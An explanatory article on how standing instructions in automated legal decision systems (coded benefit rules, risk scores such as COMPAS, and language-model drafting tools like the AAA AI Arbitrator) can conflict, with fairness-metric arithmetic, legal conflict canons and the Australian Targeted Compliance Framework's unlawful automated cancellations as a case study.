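# Detecting conflicting instructions in automated legal decision systems before deployment

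## What are automated legal decision systems, and where do their instructions come from?

An automated legal decision system is software that decides a person's legal claim or duty, or drafts the decision for an official, a judge or an arbitrator. Benefit agencies and tax offices have used such software for decades. Courts and arbitration bodies started using it later, once language models could write a passable ruling. All these systems follow standing instructions, which apply to every case the system handles, such as "apply the statute" or "treat the parties alike". Some of these instructions are in legislation, and others are in an agency's manuals, in program code, or in text that a company gives to a language model. Different people write them at different times, and they can contradict one another, which affects claimants first if nobody notices before the system is deployed.

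### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind applies coded rules. Programmers turn a legal rule into conditions and arithmetic (if the household has three members and earns less than this figure, pay that amount), and the program works through them for every claimant. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who can read the code can trace the result to a line of it. These systems usually handle pensions, benefits and taxes. Mreža's *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, a Croatian article on algorithms in the courts, reports that in 2024 the senior English judge Geoffrey Vos described decisions on pension and benefit amounts as mainly mechanical and thought that AI could save time and money on them. He also wanted a debate on whether using AI this way would breach human rights. In many such programs, no official looks at the individual case before the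 agency sends its decision. The agency is legally responsible for a decision that the program has in effect made, as happened in Australia's welfare compliance system.

A statistical score instead uses records of past cases to estimate how likely an event is in a new one, such as a defendant offending again or a claim being fraudulent. The score has no legal effect until an official or judge reads it and decides. The best-known example is COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in American criminal justice. It is known partly for an analysis, mentioned in LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, which found that the tool was more likely to label Black people as at risk of committing further crimes than white people with a similar record. The instructions in a score are easy to overlook because they are choices its designers made, such as which event to predict, which facts to use and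 where "high risk" begins.

Language models are the newest of these systems. They learn from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next, and can therefore write summaries, arguments and rulings on request. Nobody codes the legal rule into a language model. Its output depends on its training and the text it is given, and it can give different answers to the same question. Courts have so far kept a person at the end of the process. Mreža reports that Taiwan tested a tool that drafts complete judgments in drink-driving and fraud cases, with facts, legal reasoning and conclusion, for a judge to review and change.

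### Three language-model and drafting tools in practice

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit, administers arbitration, a private procedure in which the parties agree to let an arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court. It launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At launch, the tool was limited to construction disputes between two parties, without live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association has since opened it to commercial disputes of the same form.

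Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), both parties must opt in to "a preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator, which a human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, and the respondent has ten business days to answer. The claimant then has ten business days to submit evidence and legal authority, the respondent has ten to do the same, and the claimant has ten to reply. The software summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects to that person on grounds such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the software appoints another.

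The software then writes up the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties comment. The parties then see nothing more until the award. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the remaining steps. The software summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis. Finally, it drafts an award, and the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing it. Once the award is out, the arbitrator can correct arithmetic errors but cannot revisit the decision on the claims.

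The final decision therefore belongs to the human arbitrator, and the association says its AI "does not make case decisions on its own". The phrase "preliminary decision" in its rules is slightly inconsistent with that. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators may become reviewers of machine output, because people who check a machine's recommendation tend to accept it even when it is wrong (automation bias). The timetable gives some support to this concern, because the issue analysis, the draft and the human review must all fit into the five business days between the parties' comments and the award, unless the association grants an extension for exceptional circumstances.

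Learned Hand is a commercial tool for courts. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot with it in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reported that half a dozen civil judges had access. The software summarises motions (parties' requests for rulings) and drafts tentative rulings, using samples of the judge's own writing. It also compares each sentence of a draft with the cited sources. The judge makes the final decision and has to review and edit the draft before adopting it. One Los Angeles judge outside the pilot doubted that this review is enough, because even a rejected draft becomes a reference point.

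It is unclear how much the tool has affected real cases. In a spring 2026 article carried by LAist, a court spokesperson said that testing uses motions that judges have already decided. But the contract, worth about $314,000, allows tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether the parties know about the tool. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results when the article appeared.

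Frauke (*Frankfurter Urteils-Konfigurator Elektronisch*, roughly "electronic Frankfurt judgment configurator") is a narrower tool that a Frankfurt court tested on air passengers' claims. Courts receive these claims in bulk. The load at the Cologne local court, which hears cases against Lufthansa, is about 37,300 proceedings, according to a paper from the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. According to the vendor's slides, IBM's *KI basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (2024), the software extracts information from the parties' pleadings, proposes blocks of standard text that fit this information and the outcome, and fills in the details. The outcome is an input to Frauke's drafting, whereas the AI Arbitrator proposes an outcome in its draft award. Judges make the decision, and they edit and finalise the text. Frauke is also fairly typical of Germany, where courts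 have moved only a few AI tools from trial into live operation and concentrate on standardised steps, according to a paper from the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

### The legal duties behind a decision

A decision drafted by software must still meet long-standing legal requirements, including impartiality and legal compliance. Impartiality means that legally irrelevant facts about a party do not change the result. A claim should have the same outcome whether the claimant's name is Smith or Okafor. If a statute makes a personal fact such as age relevant, an impartial official must take it into account. Legal compliance means reaching only outcomes that the governing law permits, by the steps it requires, so an agency that pays the right sum but skips a compulsory hearing has not complied.

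Discretion is a legal power to choose between outcomes after considering the individual case. Statutes usually grant it with the word "may". An official who *may* waive a debt in cases of hardship has to consider the hardship, while an official who *must* recover the debt has no choice. Coded rules suit "must" much better than "may" because the programmer has to decide the outcome before the case exists.

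Many legal systems also impose a duty to give reasons, which requires the decision-maker to explain the result to the person it affects. That person can then decide whether to appeal, and a court can check the explanation against the law. The amount of explanation required varies from one body to another. In an AI Arbitrator case, the software drafts "brief reasoning" along with the award, and the arbitrator adopts or changes it.

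Several of these duties can bind the same judge at once. The Oberlandesgericht Bremen's *Grundlagenpapier KI* (2026), a German court paper on AI, lists constitutional limits on such tools, including the judge's duty to follow statute, the ban on discrimination and the parties' right to be heard. The American Arbitration Association's rules require the human arbitrator to be impartial, and the association can disqualify an arbitrator for bias. The software is covered only by a general commitment to "fairness, transparency, and keeping people at the center of decisions".

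### From statute to code

Several layers of text lie between a duty of this sort and a running program, and each adds something. The income limit for SNAP, the United States food assistance program, is a convenient rule to trace through these layers.

The top layer is a statute passed by Congress. It excludes most households whose gross income exceeds 130 percent of the federal poverty line, but exempts households with an elderly or disabled member from this test. The limit is monthly, but many people are paid weekly. The next layer, a Department of Agriculture regulation, therefore lets a state agency multiply weekly pay by 4.3, use the conversion figure from its cash-assistance program, or use the exact monthly amount if the agency can anticipate it. The agency's policy staff choose among these options in the policy manual that caseworkers use.

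Programmers need more precise instructions than those in a caseworker's manual, so analysts at the agency or its contractor write business rules, which restate the legal rule in operational terms. A business rule for the income limit would name the form field that holds gross pay and specify whether to round before or after multiplying and what to do if the field is empty. Programmers then write the code from the business rules.

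These lower layers can determine the outcome of a case. Suppose the income limit for a household is $2,160 a month and its only earner makes $500 a week. If the system multiplies weekly pay by 4.3, the monthly income is $2,150 and the household passes. If it uses 4.33, which is closer to the number of weeks in a month, the income is $2,165 and the household fails. Congress did not choose the multiplier, so a claimant who reads only the statute could not find out why she lost.

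### The layers of a language model

When a language model drafts the decision, a system prompt replaces much of the code. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before it receives any case. It might tell the model to act as a benefits officer's assistant, follow the policy manual and stay neutral between applicant and agency. The deployer's staff or an outside vendor writes it in ordinary language. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) mentions "structured legal prompt libraries" for the AI Arbitrator. The association's published rules also restrict the software to considering only the position, argument and evidence in the parties' submissions.

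The system adds other text to the prompt while it runs. Learned Hand adds samples of a judge's writing. JudgeGPT, an assistant that researchers tested with trial judges in Pakistan, searches a database of 128,292 rulings and 943 laws. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* explains that JudgeGPT picks the ten most relevant passages for each query. The model answers from those ten, so the search software partly determines which law the model applies. If the search misses an exception to a rule, the model may never see it.

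Instructions can also come from the training data, the text from which the model learned. Most of it comes from the model's developer, and a deployer can add its own. The AI Arbitrator's makers used more than 1,500 past construction awards and, according to Gowling WLG, refined the tool with construction practitioners and the association's arbitrators, in collaboration with the consultancy McKinsey. The arbitrators who made those awards were only settling individual disputes, but their habits can become instructions that nobody can look up because they were never written down. Gorer argues that if past awards consistently favoured certain contract clauses, the system may reproduce that tendency in its drafts.

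The developer also writes a model specification, a document that states how its model should behave, and uses it in training. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", and Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution. These documents cover the model's general conduct with all users, such as honesty, fairness and whose instructions take precedence. They were not written with a particular court's motions in mind. Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a single draft ruling may reflect more than one developer's idea of good conduct.

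### Why nobody need read the layers together

Each of these authors is responsible for one layer. Legislators do not review code, and a programmer can implement the business rules correctly without reading the statute. The engineer who writes a system prompt cannot read the training data, which is too large and often confidential. An arbitrator or judge reviews a draft in one case and can do so conscientiously without seeing the prompt. The arbitration rules let a party ask for copies of case documents but have no provision on prompts.

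The layers also change on separate schedules. The rules in force on the filing date govern an AI Arbitrator case to the end. They do not fix the software version in the same way, and the association has already published notes for release 1.6. Anyone who compared all the layers at launch would have to compare them again after each update to any layer.

Even senior court officials may not know all the plans for a system. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Los Angeles court's technology advisory committee, told reporters in an LAist article that until recently she had not known Learned Hand might one day be used beyond civil cases. The contract included that possibility, but judges there don't take part in contract negotiations for ethical reasons.

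## When do impartiality and legal compliance conflict?

Two instructions conflict when some possible set of facts triggers both and no outcome obeys both. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* (Relac, 2025) defines conflicts between legal norms in much the same way. Both conditions are necessary. "Reject late appeals" and "accept appeals that arrive on time" require different outcomes, but they don't conflict because no appeal is both late and on time. "Decide within thirty days" and "give reasons" often apply to the same appeal, but they don't conflict either, because an official can do both.

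The definition requires only a possible case, so a conflict can be identified before deployment, when the system has not yet decided any real cases. A concrete case in which both instructions apply is called a witness case. It is usually the most convincing evidence of a conflict, because a sceptic can check its facts against each instruction.

### A late appeal

The following example is invented. A benefits agency uses software to decide appeals, and the software has two standing instructions.

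- Instruction A: "Apply the 30-day deadline to everyone and give no weight to personal circumstances."
- Instruction B: "Apply the Act."

The Act, also invented, sets a 30-day deadline but requires the agency to accept a late appeal if illness caused the delay. An appeal arrives on day 41 from a claimant who was in hospital. Instruction A requires the system to reject it, and instruction B requires the system to accept it. (Accepting an appeal only means considering it. The claimant may still lose.)

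| Appeal arrives | Claimant's situation | Outcome under A | Outcome under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | In good health | Accept | Accept |
| Day 20 | In hospital | Accept | Accept |
| Day 41 | Forgot the deadline | Reject | Reject |
| Day 41 | In hospital, which caused the delay | Reject | Accept |

Only the last row is a witness case. Agency staff who tested the system on only the other three appeals would see it follow both instructions and might reasonably conclude that the instructions do not conflict.

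There are sensible reasons for Instruction A. Officials who listen to accounts of hardship may favour claimants who tell them well, and a flat deadline prevents this. It is also easy to apply, because the software needs only two dates and no medical evidence.

### Kinds of conflict

Two instructions directly contradict each other when they require opposite actions on the same facts. For example, staff might be instructed on one page of a manual to accept late appeals from hospital patients and on another page to reject them. Anyone who read both pages would notice the conflict, so the only difficulty is getting one person to read both.

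The conflict in the late appeal is harder to spot because A and B conflict only in certain cases. Legal theorists often discuss a similar example by the philosopher Carlos Alchourrón, in which drivers must stop at red lights and must not stop inside a military zone. Drivers can obey both rules until somebody installs a traffic light in a military zone.

Feis's *Are in concreto Antinomies Predictable?* describes a disagreement between two Italian theorists about whether such conflicts can be found in advance. Pierluigi Chiassoni thinks they can be found mechanically, by combining the conditions of two rules (the light is red and the car is in a military zone), combining their consequences, and checking whether a driver could comply with both. Riccardo Guastini thinks people discover these conflicts only when they apply the rules to a real case that falls under both. Feis agrees with Guastini.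 He thinks textbook examples make prediction look easy because whoever presents them already knows where the conflict is, while a lawmaker looking for an unknown conflict would need to be nearly omniscient.

Chiassoni's method is more practical for software than for a whole legal system. A program with 200 coded rules has 19,900 pairs, which is too many for a committee to check but manageable for a solver, a program that determines whether any combination of facts satisfies a set of logical conditions. Feis's objection still applies to connections that nobody has written down. For example, Instruction A mentions "personal circumstances" and the Act mentions "illness", so a person has to recognise that an illness is a personal circumstance before a solver can connect the two conditions.

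Some conflicts do no harm because a priority rule states which instruction prevails. If the agency had added "where the Act and any other instruction differ, follow the Act", A and B would still require opposite outcomes on day 41, but the system would have a clear answer. Without such a rule, the outcome depends on whoever programmed the system, or on the model. Priority rules can be missing simply because the answer seems so obvious to the lawyers that they don't think to tell the engineers.

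Two instructions can also have compatible terms but together require more money or staff than is available. Feis mentions a buyer who owes the price of two items but can pay for only one, even though the two contracts don't contradict each other.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem on a much larger scale in American benefit agencies. Federal law requires states to pay unemployment benefits "when due", and the Department of Labor considers a state's performance acceptable if 87 percent of first payments are made within two or three weeks. States have 30 days to deliver SNAP food assistance. Federal law also requires merit staffing, which means that agencies must hire and promote civil servants on ability and protect them from political pressure. In SNAP, with a few exceptions, only these civil servants may interview applicants or certify them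 as eligible. Merit staffing is partly a safeguard of impartiality, since Congress introduced it for unemployment benefits in 1939 after President Roosevelt complained of "incompetent and politically dominated personnel" in some states.

An agency with enough civil servants can meet the timeliness and quality standards while leaving eligibility decisions to merit staff. Early in the pandemic, however, new unemployment claims rose to between 11 and 33 times their previous level. Under the Department of Labor's funding model, Minnesota's agency needed about 4,000 staff but had about 1,500. Nationally, the share of first payments made within three weeks fell from roughly 90 percent to nearly 50 percent. Automation might have helped, but in January 2021 the Department issued a letter that reserved eligibility decisions for merit staff. Ho and colleagues call the result a "Hobson's choice" between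 meeting the standards and following the uncertain staffing rules. Many states prioritized the standards and experimented with AI.

The shortage outlasted the emergency in some places. In 2023 Alaska met the SNAP deadline in 39 percent of cases. Its officials said they had 142 people processing applications and needed nearly 200 to clear the backlog.

To reveal this conflict, a tester would have to describe a month's workload and the number of staff available, because a civil servant could decide any single claim on time. People who check the wording of rules do not normally ask for this information.

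### Does real impartiality ever conflict with the law?

A lawyer could object that the late appeal involves no conflict between impartiality and legal compliance, because impartiality means applying the same law to everyone. The Act's illness exception is open to every claimant, and an official who accepts this appeal favours nobody, since she would do the same for anyone else in hospital. If anything, an official who rejects the appeal is partial, because she denies one sick person something that the Act gives to all of them. On this argument, the agency worded its instruction badly, telling staff to ignore "personal circumstances" when it meant irrelevant ones.

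The objection seems right about the late appeal, because the Act makes illness legally relevant. It also suggests revising the instruction to say "Give no weight to personal circumstances unless the Act makes them relevant."

But the objection does little to help the claimant, because the software applies the sentence that the agency wrote. She loses her appeal whether the defect is in the ideal or in its wording, and anyone checking the system still has to find the conflict between the two sentences. The repaired instruction is also harder to implement. A programmer could implement the original instruction A by comparing two dates, while the repaired version requires somebody to go through the Act and list every circumstance it makes relevant.

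The objection also depends on the law settling which facts are relevant, and often it doesn't. Two conscientious officials could disagree about whether a migraine on day 29 counts as illness, or whether a child's illness counts, and then similar claimants would get different results under the same Act.

Software removes this variation, but someone still has to choose an answer. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018) examines a European regulation on rest periods for truck and bus drivers, which computers help to enforce. The regulation defines a week as Monday to Sunday, but in places the word needs its ordinary meaning of any 168 consecutive hours. The paper concludes that when such a text is unclear, programmers end up deciding what is legally correct instead of legislators. The software then treats every driver the same, which is impartial, but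 that treatment may not be what the law requires.

Impartiality and legal compliance are harder to reconcile when the law grants discretion. Suppose the Act provided that the agency "may" accept a late appeal after considering the individual case. An instruction to accept every appeal delayed by a hospital stay and reject all others would treat claimants consistently, but it would break the law because the agency would no longer be considering individual cases. English courts call this fettering a discretion. Neither the Act nor redefining impartiality as "the same law for everyone" determines how much consistency the programmer should give up for individual consideration.

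So the objection succeeds where the law is clear but someone has transcribed it badly. Such errors probably account for many of the conflicts that an agency could fix before deployment. The objection does not apply to unclear law or discretion, and it helps little where the law itself contains two incompatible ideas of equal treatment.

### How lawyers settle conflicts

When rules seem to conflict, lawyers first try to interpret them as compatible. A United Nations study group on international law describes it as a generally accepted principle that norms bearing on one issue should, as far as possible, be interpreted as creating a single set of compatible obligations. A lawyer who read instruction A this way would take "personal circumstances" to exclude any circumstance that the Act protects.

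If interpretation cannot reconcile two rules, lawyers turn to three traditional canons. Higher law prevails over lower law, so a statute overrides an agency's manual. Later law prevails over earlier law. More specific law prevails over more general law, on the assumption that its drafters had the particular situation, such as illness, in mind.

Under these canons, the agency clearly must accept the late appeal. The Act outranks an agency's instruction, and the Act's illness exception is more specific than a deadline for everyone. If the agency wrote instruction A after the Act passed, the canon on later law would favour A. But lawyers generally hold that a later, lower rule cannot defeat an earlier, higher one, as Relac notes.

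A computer program applies the canons only if someone codes them into it. The Spanish-language article *Después, mas alto y excepcional* points out that everyone accepts these canons but legislation generally does not contain them. A programmer could therefore code every sentence of the Act and the manual and still leave them out. The article also says that lawyers often use the canons to justify a solution they have already chosen.

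The canons cannot settle every conflict. They cannot determine which of two sentences takes priority if both are in the same manual, were issued on the same day and are equally general. Similarly, in the example of the traffic light in the military zone, neither rule is a special case of the other, because some red lights are outside military zones and most of a military zone has no red lights.

Sometimes the canons conflict. In a Spanish-language conference presentation on inconsistent rules, Quintero considers an earlier specific rule that clashes with a later general one, and concludes only that the specific rule *may* prevail, depending on the circumstances. The Labor Department's guidance on automation has roughly this structure. Its 2012 handbook acknowledges that some states let an automated system decide limited issues, such as whether a claimant was available for work, and permits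 this if the facts lead to only one conclusion. Its January 2021 letter reserves eligibility determinations for merit staff. The letter is later but the handbook is more specific, so the two canons would give a state official different answers, and neither document clearly outranks the other.

The canon that higher law prevails over lower law works only when the ranking is clear. *Types of normative hierarchies*, an article on Guastini's work, observes that modern legal systems are not simple vertical hierarchies. Ranking is even harder with the layers of instructions given to a language model. A statute plainly outranks a system prompt, but no legal doctrine ranks a vendor's prompt against a developer's model specification, since neither is law.

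Constitutional rights are a further exception. Burazin and Keršić (2024), in *Kritička analiza Guastinijeva shvaćanja sukoba*, explain that lawyers mostly understand these rights as principles, and that the three canons usually cannot resolve conflicts between them. Courts have developed other techniques, which generally involve judgement. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that where rules and precedents do not decide a case, a court must balance competing interests in light of the circumstances. A human judge can do this and explain her reasoning. An agency that wants software to do it must either decide beforehand how much each interest counts or leave that to a model, with no written record of the importance it gives each one.

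### When measures of equal treatment exclude one another

People usually judge the impartiality of a statistical score by comparing groups. Equal treatment can be measured in several ways, and a score can satisfy one measure only by failing another. The best-known argument about this concerns COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10.

The news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants were charged with a new crime within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

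Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It argued that COMPAS should be judged by how often a higher score was correct, and on that measure the groups were close. Among defendants with higher scores in ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are connected. Her argument uses four quantities, each of which can be calculated separately for each group:

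- The base rate, p, is the share of people in the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

Take a group of N people. There are pN reoffenders, and the score correctly flags TPR × pN of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. The incorrect flags are the remaining share, 1 − PPV, so their number is the number of correct flags multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

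FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula follows from the definitions, so it holds whether the score comes from COMPAS, a language model or a human official. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

Suppose a score is used on two groups of 2,000 people each. In both groups, it flags 70 percent of the people who reoffend (a TPR of 0.7), and 80 percent of its flags are correct (a PPV of 0.8). In the first group, the base rate is 50 percent, so the score flags 700 of the 1,000 reoffenders. It makes 875 flags in total, and the 175 wrong ones fall on 17.5 percent of the 1,000 people who do not reoffend. In the second group, the base rate is 20 percent, so the score flags 280 of the 400 reoffenders. It makes 350 flags in total, and the 70 wrong ones fall on 4.4 percent of the 1,600 people who do not reoffend. A person who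 will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

A designer could equalise the false-positive rates by flagging more people in the second group. Reaching 17.5 percent with the same true-positive rate would mean flagging 280 non-reoffenders alongside the 280 reoffenders. A flag would then be right 80 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second, so a judge who interpreted every flag the same way would misread it for at least one group.

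The effect is small if the base rates are close. With base rates of 20 and 22 percent, the false-positive rates would be 4.4 and 4.9 percent, a difference few people would complain about. In Chouldechova's Broward County data, the base rates were 39 percent for white defendants and 51 percent for black defendants. If we use ProPublica's counts and assign both groups the PPV and TPR of all defendants combined, the formula gives false-positive rates of about 26 percent for white defendants and 42 percent for black defendants. The gap ProPublica found was somewhat larger, but most of it would have appeared with any score of similar accuracy that had the same PPV and TPR for both groups.

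*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data set. The error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent and affected the predictive values, but had little impact on the false-positive and false-negative rates. The base rates count people whom the police caught and prosecutors charged, so if the police watch one group more closely, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing. The formula still holds for such data, but users of the score should be more cautious about treating the base rates as facts about the defendants.

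Other measures have the same difficulty. Statistical parity, for instance, requires the score to flag the same share of each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible, leaving aside special cases such as equal base rates. (Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group.)

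Unlike the conflict in the late appeal, this one appears only in the results for many people. An official can decide any one defendant's case without breaking a rule about group averages, so no individual file is a witness case. Tests for biased outcomes therefore need large sets of cases.

Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on what the score is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look. For detention, it favours equal false-positive rates, because a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. Chouldechova calculates how unequal error rates could affect sentences under a simple policy in which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. If those penalties were ten months apart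 and the error rates were the ones ProPublica found, then among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve about two months more on average than white defendants.

### Equal treatment and equal effects in law

Discrimination law has a version of the same problem. Many legal systems forbid decision-makers to treat people differently because of protected traits such as race or sex (called "disparate treatment" in American law). Many also restrict rules that don't mention a trait but put one group at a particular disadvantage ("disparate impact").

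Regulators need to measure unequal effects, and statistical parity is often convenient. As *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) explains, equal error rates require a reliable record of the true outcome, which may not exist. An employer, for example, never learns how well rejected applicants would have done. The four-fifths rule from American employment practice uses selection rates instead. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a selection rate for a protected group below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

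The invented score with a PPV of 0.8 would fail this test. It leaves 56 percent of the first group unflagged and 82.5 percent of the second, a ratio of about 68 percent, even though the score might never have used race or sex as an input. A designer could fix the ratio with a separate cut-off for each group, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes separate cut-offs as a way to equalise error rates too. But the software then needs each person's group as an input and has to treat people with the same score differently because of it. For employment tests, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly prohibits different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

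The city of New Haven faced a conflict between its duty not to treat people differently by race and its duty to avoid unjustified unequal effects on racial groups. It discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black candidates, and it feared a lawsuit over unequal effects. Firefighters who had passed sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Court held that an employer can take a race-conscious step of this kind only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for the unequal effects.

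That ruling works as a priority rule, but a programmer could hardly code it because lawyers have to argue about what counts as strong evidence. An agency that removes race and sex from all its records can also no longer measure whether its decisions affect one group more than another, even though removing them from the data looks like the safest way to obey the ban on using them.

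## How have government systems settled such conflicts without anyone noticing?

A program has to produce an outcome in every case, so when two instructions conflict, it follows one of them. If it doesn't record or report that it set the other aside, this is a silent resolution. In systems built from coded rules, a silent resolution looks like normal operation because the program follows its business rules, no error message appears, and the claimant gets the usual letter. The best-documented example is from Australia, where the ombudsman investigated it twice in 2025.

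### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians who receive income support while looking for work have "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has penalised people who repeatedly fail to meet them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. A separate agency, Services Australia, pays, reduces and cancels the benefits.

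A job seeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements, and anyone it considers capable enters the "penalty zone". There the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person must then wait four weeks and apply again.

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 governs these penalties, which apply when someone has persistently failed to meet obligations and has not shown a reasonable excuse. Until 8 April 2022, it provided that the decision-maker "must" then reduce or cancel the payment. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official who rejected the excuse now also had to consider whether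 a penalty was appropriate in that person's circumstances. The government's example was someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

The software did not change. As soon as an official recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment. This had been correct under the old wording, which left nothing more to decide. The new wording of the Act required an official to decide whether to cancel, which conflicted with the program's instruction because the system cancelled the payment before anyone could make that decision.

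Every job seeker who reached this point was therefore a witness case, even if a careful official would have cancelled their payments anyway, because legal compliance covers the required steps as well as the outcome. *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second investigation, reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 percent of people using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

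An official took part in all these cases, which probably made the failure harder to see. Anyone reviewing a file would have found a human decision about the excuse, followed by a cancellation, with nothing to show that the second decision had never been made.

### How two agencies missed the change

DEWR had instructed its own lawyers to draft the amendment and believed nothing would change in practice. It told the Ombudsman that the intent was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". Its policy staff knew the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed the lawyers knew this too. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what "may" implied. As a result, DEWR gave no legal consideration to how the amendment would affect automated cancellations.

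Services Australia came closest to finding the problem. In April 2021, a year before the amendment took effect, DEWR sent it a draft of the bill. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet about this and its other questions. The agencies met on 27 April. DEWR wrote afterwards that the bill would support existing processes, and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the government introduced the bill a month later. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had concluded that the bill would not affect its work.

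Services Australia had asked the right question, but DEWR answered by describing its own intention. The official who later had to decide a case had to follow the wording Parliament enacted.

Testing did not catch the conflict either. DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, and nobody had revised the cancellation process to reflect the new discretion. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that lacked support in legislation, but its staff assumed that the automated cancellations were lawful.

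These checks did find other kinds of error. Between April 2020 and September 2024, DEWR identified five coding errors in the same system, at least two of them through routine assurance work or analysis of the business rules. The first two had kept people in the penalty zone too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. A comparison between a program and its business rules can reveal that sort of mistake, but it cannot reveal business rules that have fallen behind the statute. (A later review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the system's logic was out of line with the legislation more generally.)

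Traceability, a documented link between each coded rule and the provision that authorises it, would have led anyone amending section 42AF(2) to the cancellation rule. A single test case could also have exposed the conflict. If a tester following the new section had rejected a fictional job seeker's excuse, the system would have cancelled his payment before she could decide to let him keep it.

The 2022 legislation contained a safeguard that might have prompted such a test. It required DEWR's head, the Secretary, to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted one, but after a royal commission reported in July 2023 on Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme, DEWR deferred the framework so that it would match a government-wide approach to automated decisions. Three years after Parliament imposed the duty, the Secretary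 had still not issued the framework.

### Discovery, delay and compensation

Outside lawyers raised the problem while advising DEWR on a separate issue. The Ombudsman's reports give the following sequence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | External lawyers alert DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
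| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses cancellations under section 42AF(2), with no public announcement |
| 24 September 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations under a different provision, section 42AM |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR officers brief the Ombudsman's office |
| 28 November 2024 | DEWR mentions the pause in its published statistics |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |
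| 5 June 2025 | DEWR starts contacting those people |

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But he thought the draft advice in March 2024 gave it enough information to act. In his view, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk of its own error by waiting until July.

The system cancelled the payments of another 45 people after the July decision. They are separate from the 964 because their payments were cancelled under section 42AM, which applies when someone does not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks of being notified. The Secretary's first pause covered only the other provision, so the automation for section 42AM kept running for almost three months. The Ombudsman has since noted concerns that section 42AM cancellations may also have affected other job seekers.

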